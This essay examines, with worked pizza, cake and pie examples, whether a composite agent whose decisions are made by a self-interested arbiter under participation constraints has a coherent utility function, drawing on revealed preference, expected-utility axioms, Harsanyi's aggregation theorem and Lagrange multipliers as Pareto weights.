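# Does a composite agent run by a self-interested arbiter have a coherent utility function?

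## The arbiter's problem and what coherence means

A composite agent is a system that outsiders treat as a single chooser, although its choices result from an arrangement among several parties. Firms, households and committees are examples. People say that a firm wants to enter a market, and economists model a family's demand for heating as though one person lived in the house. But each party, or component, has its own aims, and these often conflict.

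In many such arrangements, one party, the arbiter, makes the final decision about what the composite does. The arbiter has its own aims, so it does not neutrally add up everyone's interests. Its power is limited because components can leave, hide what they know or ignore instructions. The question is whether the resulting behaviour is coherent in the decision theorist's sense. Roughly, this means that the composite has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the composite always takes the option with the highest number, or the highest average number where chance is involved.

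### The model

A menu is the set of options open to the composite on one occasion. Write U_A(x) for the arbiter's utility from option x and u_i(x) for the utility of component i. A component that refuses to take part gets r_i, its reservation level. The arbiter's problem is then:

choose x from the menu to maximize U_A(x), subject to u_i(x) ≥ r_i for every component i.

The inequality is the participation constraint. This problem is well known in contract theory, where the arbiter is an employer, or "principal". In the simplest version in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, an employer who can observe a worker's effort chooses the effort and a wage for each level of output. The employer maximizes its own payoff, subject only to the condition that the wage, less the disutility of the effort, is worth at least the worker's reservation level.

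A small example will serve from here on. There is one component, its reservation level is 5, and the menu holds three outcomes.

| Outcome | Arbiter's utility | Component's utility |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 5 |
| c | 0 | 12 |

The arbiter wants a, but a gives the component 0, and the component can get 5 by refusing. The component would accept b or c. Of these the arbiter likes b better, so it settles for b and gets 4 where it would have liked 10. (This assumes that it cannot offer lotteries over the outcomes. If it can, it does better than b.)

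So far everyone knows everything. Often a component has private information, or takes actions that the arbiter does not control, and then the arbiter faces incentive constraints as well. Suppose the component's reservation level is either 0 or 5 and only the component knows which. The arbiter might plan to ask, and to pick a on hearing "0" and b on hearing "5". The plan fails. A component whose level is really 0 gets nothing by admitting it and 5 by lying, so it lies. Any rule that relies on honest answers has to satisfy a further condition:

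for each component, whatever it privately knows, the expected utility from a truthful report is at least the expected utility from any false one.

If the arbiter picks b regardless of the answer, the component with reservation level 0 gets 5. Its rent is the excess over its reservation level, which here is 5.

The arbiter could run auctions, votes or rounds of haggling, but whatever it can achieve with these, it can also achieve with a rule that gives components no reason to lie. This is the revelation principle, which several economists proved in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The notes on mechanism design from MIT OpenCourseWare give the short proof. An equilibrium of a scheme is a pattern of messages from which no component gains by departing alone. The arbiter can replace any scheme and its equilibrium with a new rule, under which it asks each component what it knows and then sends,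 on its behalf, the message it would have sent under the old scheme. If a component could gain by lying under the new rule, it could already have gained by sending a different message under the old scheme, so the old pattern would not have been an equilibrium. Roger Myerson extended the result to components that also act. In that case the arbiter recommends actions, and the constraints cover obedience as well as truthtelling.

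The principle applies only if the arbiter can commit to its rule and the parties cannot renegotiate later. Even then, the honest equilibrium may be one of several, and the components may do better in another, so the model is a more reliable guide to what the arbiter can hope for than to what it will get.

### Reading preferences off choices

An outsider sees none of these constraints, only menus and choices. A choice function is the full record: for every menu, the option the composite takes. Choosing x when y was available reveals a preference for x over y. In the example, with the reservation level fixed at 5, the composite takes b from any menu that holds b and an alternative, and it takes c from the menu {a, c}. The revealed ranking is b, then c, then a. (If a is the only option the component walks out, so a complete list would include refusal as an option too.)

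When a record of this kind includes a choice from every menu of a finite set of options, some ranking fits the choices if and only if they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that removing options the chooser did not take leaves the choice unchanged. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives this standard result. For records that allow ties, the corresponding condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Schenone (2023) explains that this axiom guarantees both that the revealed preference is complete and transitive and that it accounts for the choices. When the axiom fails, at least one of these does not hold, but an observer cannot tell which from the failure alone.

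Even sensible people can violate this condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken the apple had there been an orange as well. These choices become consistent if we treat "the last apple" and "an apple with an orange left over" as different options. That is sometimes fair, but if every option's description includes the whole menu, any record of choices fits some ranking, and coherence no longer excludes any behavior.

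The condition also has a practical side. Suppose a chooser takes x from {x, y, z} but y from {x, y}. It ends up with x if someone offers all three at once, but with y if they first ask whether it wants z and offer x and y only after it says no. Rubinstein and Salant point out that, for a chooser we regard as a mere input-output device, having a ranking just means that the order of the questions does not affect the result.

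### The four axioms

A ranking of outcomes doesn't measure how much better one is than another. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure these differences from choices among lotteries, which are options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities. Their theorem assumes four conditions.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. A person who cannot say whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach sixty has incomplete preferences. If preference is nothing more than choice, completeness seems automatic, because an agent that must choose always chooses something, but this is harder to accept for composite agents. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous vote. With one member preferring pepperoni and one preferring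 mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has.

Transitivity means that an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The usual example of what can go wrong without it is a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less.

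Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people will accept a small chance of death by crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though they would deny that any chance of death is worth ten dollars.

The independence condition causes most of the trouble. If an agent prefers p to q, it must also prefer p mixed with any r to q mixed with r in the same proportion. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that violates this condition. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400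 on the rest. Many people choose the first option. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the second, which violates independence because both options changed in the same way.

An agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u on outcomes. This function is unique up to scale and origin. For example, suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. Scoring Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead gives Bangkok 4 and describes the same preferences.

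The two columns in the table above are therefore on separate scales, and the theorem doesn't justify saying that c benefits the component more than a benefits the arbiter. Doubling every number in the component's column, along with the component's reservation level, would not change any choice.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Pareto weights

John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem relates a composite's utility function to those of its components. It assumes that every individual satisfies the four axioms, that the group's own ranking of lotteries satisfies them too, and that the group meets the Pareto condition, which requires it to respect unanimity. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so must the group, and if in addition someone finds it better, the group must rank it higher. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, and the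 weight on each individual's utility is called its Pareto weight.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the reason with an example about fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Two lotteries are each decided by a fair coin. In the first, either both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In the second, exactly one of them gets the fruit they want and the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same odds in both lotteries, so neither cares which lottery they get, and by the Pareto condition the group must be indifferent too. If the group's utility is zero when both get coconuts, the value of pleasing both must then equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. When only Ann's outcome varies, the group has to follow her preferences, so its utility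 is her utility times a constant, which is her weight.

What we can conclude about the weights depends on which unanimity premise we assume. Pivato sets out the versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the premise requires only that the group be indifferent whenever everyone is, the weights can be negative. If it also requires the group to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, the weights are nonnegative. The full condition above makes them positive. They are unique up to a common factor if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not.

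In the running example, equal weights give totals of 10 for a, 9 for b and 12 for c, so c has the largest sum. Halving the component's weight changes the totals to 10, 6.5 and 6, which makes a the largest and leaves the component with 0 when it could have had 5 by refusing. This can happen because maximizing a weighted sum doesn't guarantee each party a minimum. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, raises the same difficulty for parties that try to settle their weights by putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale, since the resulting compromise can leave a party worse off than no compromise. Neither weighting selects b, which the arbiter actually chooses, and it isn't clear whether the multipliers on its constraints can supply weights that do.

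Harsanyi's theorem therefore helps less here than it first appears to. It assumes that the group is coherent, meaning that it satisfies the four axioms, and derives the form of the group's utility function. Whether the composite satisfies those axioms is the question here. The theorem's Pareto condition is easier to meet when the only constraints are participation constraints. If the menu held an option that everyone, including the arbiter, preferred to the arbiter's pick, that option would satisfy the same constraints and the arbiter would have chosen it.

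*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a machine that acts for two parties and may randomize among its policies. Randomizing makes the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities a convex polygon. Every point on the polygon's Pareto frontier, where neither party can gain without the other losing, maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities. This result requires no axioms about the machine's preferences, but the weights depend on the polygon. If the menu of policies changes, the polygon changes too, and there may be no single pair of weights that works for both menus. Harsanyi's conclusion is stronger because the same weights apply to every menu.

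Both results, in their simple form, also need a common prior, meaning that the parties start with the same probabilities. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will turn out red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Giving the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly has an expected value of 27 for each of them, compared with 20 for splitting it. No machine that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can give them both an expected 27. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by weakening the unanimity premise, because they think a group need not endorse an agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018) regard differing probabilities as a challenge to any use of the theorem, because economists' standard framework is Leonard Savage's, in which people hold their own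 probabilities. Most of what follows assumes a common prior, which gives the arbiter's composite its best chance of being coherent.

### Three separate questions

The question "Does the composite have a utility function?" can mean at least three things, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The question can mean whether some utility function fits the composite's choices. In the example, a function that assigns 2 to b, 1 to c and 0 to a fits its choices among sure outcomes when the reservation level is held at 5. This leaves open whether its choices among lotteries satisfy independence.

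Coherence can also mean that the same utility function fits the composite's choices across menus and over time. If the component's reservation level rises from 5 to 6, perhaps because it has had a better offer elsewhere, the composite chooses c from the same three outcomes. If the level falls to 0, the composite chooses a. Nobody's preferences have changed, but an observer who cannot see the reservation level sees three different favourites on the same menu. No single utility function fits all three choices, although one can be found for each choice separately.

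Finally, the utility function that fits a composite's choices need not belong to either party. The ranking b, c, a is neither the arbiter's, which is a, b, c, nor the component's, which is c, b, a. With hidden information, the candidates for the function include "virtual" utilities, which are adjusted for the incentive constraints and are nobody's. Rubinstein and Salant separate behavioural preferences, which are whatever ranking fits the choices, from mental preferences, which are what the chooser actually cares about. They imagine a person who, through some fault, always picks what makes him least happy. His choices perfectly fit a ranking that is the reverse of his real one. For institutions and machines, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows only preferences reconstructed from choice, with no claim that they describe a state of mind. The parties inside a composite may well have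 mental preferences, but a match between one party's preferences and the composite's choices can mislead. At a reservation level of 6, the composite takes c, the component's favourite, and so appears to serve the component, although the arbiter is still making the choice to maximize its own payoff.

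## The argument that contracts turn components into one maximizer

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group satisfies the four axioms. Another argument tries to explain why a group would come to satisfy them. Components that disagree keep missing chances to do better, so they sign contracts to stop missing them, and eventually the composite acts like a single utility maximizer. Its premises are roughly these:

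1. A committee whose members can each veto a change has incomplete preferences.
2. Incomplete preferences leave gains that the members could capture with a randomized contract.
3. Members who bargain keep signing such contracts until they reach the Pareto frontier.
4. Every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities.
5. The weights then stay fixed, so the weighted sum is the composite's utility function.

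Nothing here mentions an arbiter. It helps to see how far the argument gets without one first.

### Vetoes and missing preferences

The committee in *Why Subagents?* keeps whichever of pepperoni and mushroom it already has, because one member or the other vetoes any swap. It prefers both toppings together to either alone, and either alone to plain cheese. We could assign 1 to pepperoni and 2 to mushroom, or the reverse, and match all of those preferences. But either assignment wrongly implies that the committee would swap the lower-numbered topping for the higher-numbered one.

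An outsider can't exploit this to drain money from the committee, because that would take a circle of trades, and no circle exists when every trade needs every member's consent. *Why Subagents?* points out that, conversely, any preferences without cycles can be represented by a committee whose members each have a utility function, and which moves from one option to another only if no member loses. It adds that if the number of options is finite, so is the number of members.

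Markets are a larger example. A market accepts a trade if its traders can arrange things so that none of them loses, but in general it has no utility function. What it buys next depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on what happened earlier. Two markets with identical prices can therefore later hold different portfolios. The traders will never agree simply to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions.

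The first premise therefore looks safe, provided that the vetoes are real and the members use them whenever a change would hurt them.

### What a contract can gain

With only pepperoni and mushroom on offer, no contract can benefit both members, because any shift of probability towards pepperoni helps one and hurts the other. Incomplete preferences are wasteful only when the committee ranks two options but cannot compare either of them with a third. Suppose the members are Nina and Omar, and the kitchen also has anchovies.

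| Pizza | Nina's utility | Omar's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 2 | 0 |

Nina and Omar each prefer pepperoni to mushroom by one unit. Nina likes anchovy best and Omar likes it least, so the committee has no preference between anchovy and either other topping.

The kitchen sends mushroom or anchovy, depending on a fair coin flip. If mushroom arrives, the waiter offers to change it for anchovy. If anchovy arrives, he offers to change it for pepperoni. Omar vetoes the change to anchovy and Nina vetoes the change to pepperoni, so they eat whatever arrives. Here are the expected utilities of that policy and the three alternatives.

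| Policy | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both changes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 2 | 0 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both changes | 1.5 | 1 |

They each do better by accepting both changes than by refusing both. Under the vetoes they have an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. If they accept both changes, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, so half a unit of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni and each of them gains half a unit of utility. They could also agree to accept each change only with some probability q. That moves q/2 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, a change the waiter never offers, and gives each of them q/2 units of utility.

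The contract works because Omar gives way if the coin lands one way and Nina gives way if it lands the other. They have to sign before the toss, since afterwards one of them has only something to lose. (If they could pay each other in cash, and a dollar were worth one unit to each, they wouldn't need the contract. Nina could pay Omar on the spot to accept the anchovies, and Omar could pay Nina to give them up.)

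### From one contract to fixed weights

Here bargaining takes the members to the frontier in one step, because once they accept both changes, nothing on the list is better for one and no worse for the other. In general, the members also have to know each other's utilities, write the contract with little effort or expense, and trust that it will hold. A member may gain by exaggerating how much he dislikes anchovies, and hidden information of this kind can stop a bargain well short of the frontier.

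The step from the frontier to a weighted sum is sound if the members can randomize and share the same probabilities, for the reason Critch and Russell's polygon illustrates. With equal weights, the four policies in the table score 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5, so accepting both scores highest. But it also scores highest if Omar's weight is between half and twice Nina's, so the contract only narrows the weights to a range.

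This is a problem for the last premise. Suppose that next week Nina and Omar must decide whether to go out. Going out is worth 3 to Nina and −4 to Omar, and staying in is worth 0 to each. The weighted sum favours going out if Omar's weight is half of Nina's, but staying in if their weights are equal. Both sets of weights fit everything the committee did about the pizza, so Nina and Omar have to bargain again. The second bargain need not use the weights that an observer might have inferred from the first.

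The weights do stay fixed if the members share the same probabilities and sign a single contract that covers every choice they will ever face and is never renegotiated. If this contract maximizes a weighted sum at the start, it keeps maximizing the same sum after any event the members thought possible. Otherwise, they could have replaced the part of the plan that follows that event with something better, and the new plan would have scored higher at the start. A series of small contracts, each an improvement on the last, doesn't guarantee fixed weights.

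### A third party who charges a fee

Once the coin has landed on mushroom, Omar is tempted to break the contract. Accepting the anchovies leaves him a full unit worse off, and he would have got the change to pepperoni in return only if the coin had landed the other way. Nina has the same temptation when it does. Somebody has to find the deal, write it down and hold them both to it, and whoever does so can ask for a share of the gains.

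Suppose an arbiter offers to take over the committee's decisions and carry out the contract. Nina and Omar have no cash, so the arbiter asks for kitchen work instead, which is a nuisance to them and useful to the arbiter. Their reservation levels are what they get under the vetoes, 1 for Nina and 0.5 for Omar. The contract gives them 1.5 and 1, so the arbiter can ask each of them for work that makes them half a unit worse off, and they will have no reason to refuse. They now get pepperoni half the time, but the work leaves each of them exactly as well off as under the vetoes. In practice the arbiter would presumably leave them a little better off, to make sure they sign.

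So an arbiter without rivals can take the whole gain as its fee. Nina and Omar end with 1 and 0.5, when a free contract would have given them 1.5 and 1, so the result is not on their own frontier. If a second arbiter offers the same service, the two arbiters will undercut each other until the fee is close to the cost of the work, and the components will keep most of the gain.

An arbiter may also take its share through the choice of pizza. Suppose it wants no kitchen work but gets one unit of utility whenever the committee eats mushroom. The coin gives mushroom at most half the time, so the arbiter would like to keep every mushroom pizza. Nina must still get an expected 1, and if the committee keeps every mushroom pizza, she gets that only if it keeps every anchovy pizza too. The arbiter therefore refuses both changes. The committee eats what it ate under the vetoes, so an outsider who saw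 only the pizzas could not tell that an arbiter had taken charge.

These results are still efficient if we count the arbiter as a member of the group, as a defender of the argument can point out. When the arbiter takes its fee in kitchen work, nobody can make Nina or Omar better off without giving the arbiter less. When it wants mushrooms, refusing both changes maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights of 6 on the arbiter, 3 on Nina and 1 on Omar. The sum is 6.5, and no other policy exceeds 6.

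But the reply weakens the original claim, which was that components who bargain become a maximizer of a sum of their own utilities. The sum now also includes the arbiter's utility, and the components' weights may reflect little more than what it takes to keep them from leaving. The reply is also nearly impossible to refute, because an arbiter that maximizes its own payoff and breaks ties in favour of the others will always choose something efficient for the group that includes it, however badly the components do. Efficiency in this wider sense therefore can't show that the composite serves its components.

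### Does incompleteness waste anything?

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who wants to design machines with incomplete preferences, disputes the argument's second premise. The wasted gain came from the rule of keeping what you have unless a change benefits every member, which is one of several ways to interpret "no preference". Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, takes an agent to lack a preference between two options when it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. He objects to the keep-what-you-have interpretation partly because some choices have no obvious status quo.

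The difference matters in the pizza example because an agent that tosses its own coin over each change accepts half the time, just as it would under the contract with q = 1/2. It captures half of the available gain without signing anything.

Choosing at random can, however, leave the agent with an option it ranks below one it gave up. Suppose it starts with a pepperoni pizza. It might trade pepperoni for anchovy, since it has no preference between them, and then trade anchovy for mushroom for the same reason, even though it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) discusses a sequence of trades like this, devised by the philosopher Ruth Chang, and notes that the agent's preferences never force it to make them. The agent can also protect itself by adopting a policy of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. An agent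 that gave up pepperoni will then refuse mushroom. The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices.

The contract argument is mainly about gains that the committee passes up, so avoiding losses is only half of what's needed. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) addresses both losses and forgone gains. It argues against John Wentworth and David Lorell's claim that agents with incomplete preferences play strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse by the agent's own preferences than another it could have followed. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans rather than single trades, rules out any plan to which it strictly prefers another, and chooses freely among the rest. Petersen proves that an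 agent can follow such a rule, even under uncertainty, without accepting a sure loss or forgoing a sure gain.

The rule excludes refusing both of the waiter's offers, since accepting them is better on each of the two utilities that make up the agent's preferences. It allows the other three policies. The agent wastes nothing, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Wentworth answered in the comments that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent first picks one of the permitted plans and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that picking a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. The agent might pick a different plan if offered the same choice again, and someone who had inferred a preference from the first choice would make a false prediction.

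Wentworth and Petersen seem to be answering different questions. Wentworth is right that a utility function will fit what the agent does on a single run, which is the weakest of the three kinds of coherence set out earlier. But an observer who wants to predict the agent needs a function that also fits the next run, and Petersen is right that this one may not.

The agent's behavior over a long life is less clear. Thornley concedes in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents following these policies act as if they were gradually filling in their missing preferences, and that with enough variety in their choices they will eventually behave like agents whose preferences are complete. Petersen's results suggest a limit to this. Suppose the options are sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but no two from different classes. Under some assumptions, including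 that chance plays no part, the agent will always pick arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. Pepperoni and mushroom form one class here and anchovy forms another. The agent may learn never to end with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, but it need never settle on a preference between pepperoni and anchovy.

Petersen's rule seems a good answer to the claim that incompleteness must be wasteful for a single agent, but a weaker one for a composite. A single agent with no preference between mushroom and anchovy gives up nothing when it follows its plan and takes the anchovies, whereas Omar gives up a unit. Petersen makes a related point in the same exchange, that building a group out of several agents is different from building one agent with incomplete preferences. A committee can adopt Petersen's rule only if something holds its members to the plan after the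 coin has landed, so it still needs the contract or the arbiter.

### Caring about the deal

The pizza table lists utilities only for pizzas, but people often also care how a result was reached. Nina may resent handing her vote to somebody else, or think that friends shouldn't need contracts. If signing lowers each member's utility by more than half a unit, the contract makes both worse off, and the committee loses nothing by keeping its vetoes.

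One reply is to include the deal in the description of the outcome, so that "pepperoni by contract" and "pepperoni by agreement on the night" are different options with different utilities. The argument then works as before. But as with the polite dinner guest, the more circumstances we include in each option, the less we learn from finding a utility function that fits the choices.

### A dictator who promised to be fair

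Instead of using an outsider, Nina and Omar could let Nina decide, on her promise to maximize the sum of their utilities. If she keeps the promise, she accepts both changes, and she gets 1.5 while Omar gets 1. Once Omar has given up his veto, though, Nina has no incentive to keep counting his utility. She can do better for herself by having anchovy every time, which gives her 2 and leaves Omar with 0, less than the 0.5 he had under the vetoes. Omar can foresee this, so he keeps his veto, and both miss out on the gain. Countries tolerate the inefficiency of democratic competition for much the same reason.

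One can reply that any merger the parties would settle on has to be efficient, since otherwise they would all prefer another, and that the efficient mergers are exactly the ones that maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. If several mergers tie, the parties can toss a coin to choose among them. They may even accept a very unequal result. Suppose two people value cake in strict proportion to how much they get. A maximizer that gives one of them a greater weight will give that person all the cake. Before they know who will be favoured, each would still prefer an even chance of slightly more than the whole cake to a certain half. And if each extra slice is worth less to them than the last, maximizing a weighted sum can divide the cake between them.

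This is a good argument about which agreements the parties would like to make, but it doesn't show that they can make them. Anyone who learns that they will get no more cake has a strong incentive to break the deal, and before the deal each party has a reason to lie about how much they value cake. If the parties are machines with explicit utility functions, they might avoid the first problem by jointly building a successor, checking that it will maximize the agreed sum of their utilities, and handing over their resources to it. They could still misstate their utilities beforehand, and the method is not much use if nobody can determine a machine's utility function by inspecting it.

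Some people conclude that a composite should not aim to be a maximizer. Their view, called coalitional agency, is that components that can't guarantee one another's honesty should agree on a procedure that each does best by following. For example, one member could cut the cake and the other choose, each could have the final say on certain matters, or they could vote. The procedure turns the members' aims into a decision, but there may be no utility function that its decisions maximize. This gives up some efficiency, but it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

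An arbiter with aims of its own falls somewhere between the fair dictator and the procedure. Nina and Omar don't have to believe that it cares about them, because being able to leave secures their reservation levels. What they get therefore depends on when they can leave. If they must decide before the coin is tossed, the arbiter can accept both changes and collect its fee. If they can still leave after the toss and use their vetoes, Omar will insist on at least 1 when mushroom arrives and Nina on at least 2 when anchovy does. Without side payments, the arbiter then can't make either change, and the committee behaves as it did at the start.

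## Lagrange multipliers as Pareto weights

The arbiter who wanted mushroom pizzas maximized its own payoff and gave Nina and Omar just enough to keep them from leaving. Yet its choice also maximized a weighted sum of the three utilities, with weights of 6 on the arbiter's, 3 on Nina's and 1 on Omar's. Dividing the weights by 6 doesn't change the choice and gives 1, 1/2 and 1/6. The last two are the Lagrange multipliers on Nina's and Omar's participation constraints. If multipliers always worked as weights, every choice by a self-interested arbiter would maximize some weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

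### From constraints to charges

The arbiter maximizes U_A(x) subject to u_i(x) ≥ r_i for every component. Lagrange's method lets the arbiter break these constraints but charges it for doing so. Each constraint gets a number λ_i, zero or greater, which is its multiplier. The arbiter's utility plus all the charges is called the Lagrangian:

L(x) = U_A(x) + λ_1(u_1(x) − r_1) + … + λ_n(u_n(x) − r_n).

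If an option leaves component i below its reservation level, the bracket is negative and the arbiter pays λ_i for each missing unit. If the component gets more than its reservation level, the arbiter earns a credit. Now suppose that x* has the largest Lagrangian of any option on the menu. The terms λ_i r_i are the same whatever the arbiter chooses, so we can drop them. It follows that x* also maximizes

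U_A(x) + λ_1 u_1(x) + … + λ_n u_n(x).

This is a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem. The arbiter's weight is 1 and each component's weight is its multiplier.

The multipliers are the right ones if every component accepts x* and λ_i is zero unless component i gets exactly its reservation level. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* calls the second condition complementary slackness. When both conditions hold, x* solves the arbiter's original problem. For any option the components would accept, none of the brackets is negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the arbiter's utility. At x*, the charges and credits are all zero, so the two are equal. Since no option has a larger Lagrangian than x*, no acceptable option gives the arbiter more utility.

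That argument works for any menu. Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, but warns that the method may not find one.

Economists call λ_i a shadow price. If component i's reservation level rises slightly, the arbiter's best payoff falls by λ_i times the rise, provided that the payoff changes smoothly. For larger changes, λ_i gives only a bound. Raising the level by one unit lowers the payoff by at least λ_i, and lowering the level by one unit raises the payoff by at most λ_i. A component's weight therefore measures how much payoff the arbiter must give up at the margin to keep that component, not how much the arbiter cares about it, since any such concern is already part of U_A.

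### Slack constraints, money and a pie

If the arbiter's favourite option gives every component more than it could get by refusing, the constraints are slack, so the multipliers are all zero. The composite then behaves exactly as the arbiter would on its own. In the running example, this happens if refusing would leave the component with −1. The arbiter chooses a, and the component gets 0. If the arbiter satisfies the four axioms, so does this composite.

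A component with a weight of zero can still do well. If a had been worth 20 to the component, the component would have done very well without having any influence on the choice. A component with a positive weight gets exactly its reservation level, so one that gets more must have a weight of zero. It gets more because its preferences agree with the arbiter's.

Suppose the parties can pay each other, everyone has full information, the reservation levels are fixed, and nobody runs out of cash. Suppose also that each party's utility is the dollar value it places on the outcome plus the net money it receives. If the arbiter pays component i an extra dollar, the arbiter loses one unit of utility and the component gains one, so the Lagrangian changes by λ_i − 1. If λ_i were above 1, the arbiter could increase the Lagrangian without limit by paying more, and if it were below 1, by paying less or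 charging more. So λ_i must equal 1. The payments then cancel out of the weighted sum, and the composite chooses the outcome that maximizes total surplus, which is the sum of its dollar values to all the parties.

If the numbers in the running example are dollars, the totals are 10 for a, 9 for b and 12 for c. The arbiter therefore chooses c, which it likes least, and charges the component 7. The component keeps 5, its reservation level, and the arbiter gets 7, where b would have given it 4. If the component's reservation level rises to 6, the arbiter still chooses c but charges 6. The outside offer changes how the money is divided but not which option the arbiter chooses. An outsider who ignored the payments could safely treat this composite as one person who ranks c first, then a, then b, even though neither party has that ranking.

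This depends on the component having the cash. If it can pay no more than 3, choosing c gives the arbiter only 3. The arbiter does better by choosing a and paying the component 5, which leaves 5 for itself. The total is then 10, although 12 was available.

The weights are equal in the money case because an extra dollar is worth the same to a party no matter how many it already has. With most goods, each extra unit is worth less than the last. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) uses the example of a principal and an agent who divide a pie of size 1, where each party's utility is the natural logarithm of its share. In the paper, the agent's outside option varies over time, but a single division is enough to show how the weight behaves.

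Suppose that refusing is worth as much to the component as a share r of the pie. The arbiter gives it exactly r and keeps 1 − r. If the arbiter handed over a further sliver of size ε, it would lose about ε/(1 − r) in utility and the component would gain about ε/r. At the maximum of the weighted sum the loss must equal λ times the gain, so

λ = r/(1 − r).

| Share that refusing is worth | Arbiter's share | Component's weight |
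|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 9/10 | 1/10 | 9 |

Cole and Kubler use outside options worth 1/5 and 2/3 of the pie. Moving from the first to the second raises the component's weight from 1/4 to 2, although nobody's tastes change. Someone who estimated the weight under the poorer outside option would predict that the component always gets a fifth of the pie, and would be badly wrong once that option improved.

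### What else moves the weights

The weight also depends on how much there is to share. If the pie doubles while the component's alternative is still worth a fifth of the old pie, the arbiter needs to give up only a tenth of the new one, and the component's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/9.

Adding options to the menu can have a similar effect. Suppose refusing is worth two-thirds of the pie to the component, and the arbiter becomes able to offer it a seat by the window as well. The arbiter loses nothing by giving up the seat, and the component values it as much as having its slice doubled. A third of the pie is now enough to keep the component, so its weight falls from 2 to 1/2 even though it is exactly as well off as before.

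A component's weight can change because another component's outside option changes. Say Nina and Omar share the pie with an arbiter, and each could get the equivalent of a fifth of it elsewhere. The arbiter keeps three-fifths, and Nina and Omar each have a weight of 1/3. If Omar gets an offer worth two-fifths, the arbiter is left with two-fifths, and Nina's weight rises to 1/2, although she still gets a fifth of the pie. Her weight compares her utility with the arbiter's, and an extra slice adds more to the arbiter's utility now that it has less pie.

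When a component's situation outside the arrangement gets worse, its reservation level falls, so in the pie example its weight falls just when it most needs help. The arbiter's weights reflect bargaining power, whereas the weights in Harsanyi's theorem can be read as a group's view of how much each member should count.

Small changes in the reservation level leave a constraint's multiplier at zero while the constraint is slack, and at 1 in the money case. Doubling the component's utilities and its reservation level halves the multiplier, but this is only a change of units and has no real effect. Saying that a component "counts for twice as much as the arbiter" therefore means something only once we fix a scale, such as dollars.

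### A choice that fits no weights

In the running example without payments, the component's reservation level is 5 and the arbiter chooses b. Here are the weighted sums for three values of the component's weight.

| Outcome | λ = 0.5 | λ = 5/6 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| b | 6.5 | 8.17 | 10 |
| c | 6 | 10 | 14.4 |

For b to score at least as high as a, 4 + 5λ must be at least 10, so λ must be at least 1.2. For b to score at least as high as c, 4 + 5λ must be at least 12λ, so λ can be at most 4/7, or about 0.57. No λ satisfies both, so the best outcome switches directly from a to c as λ increases.

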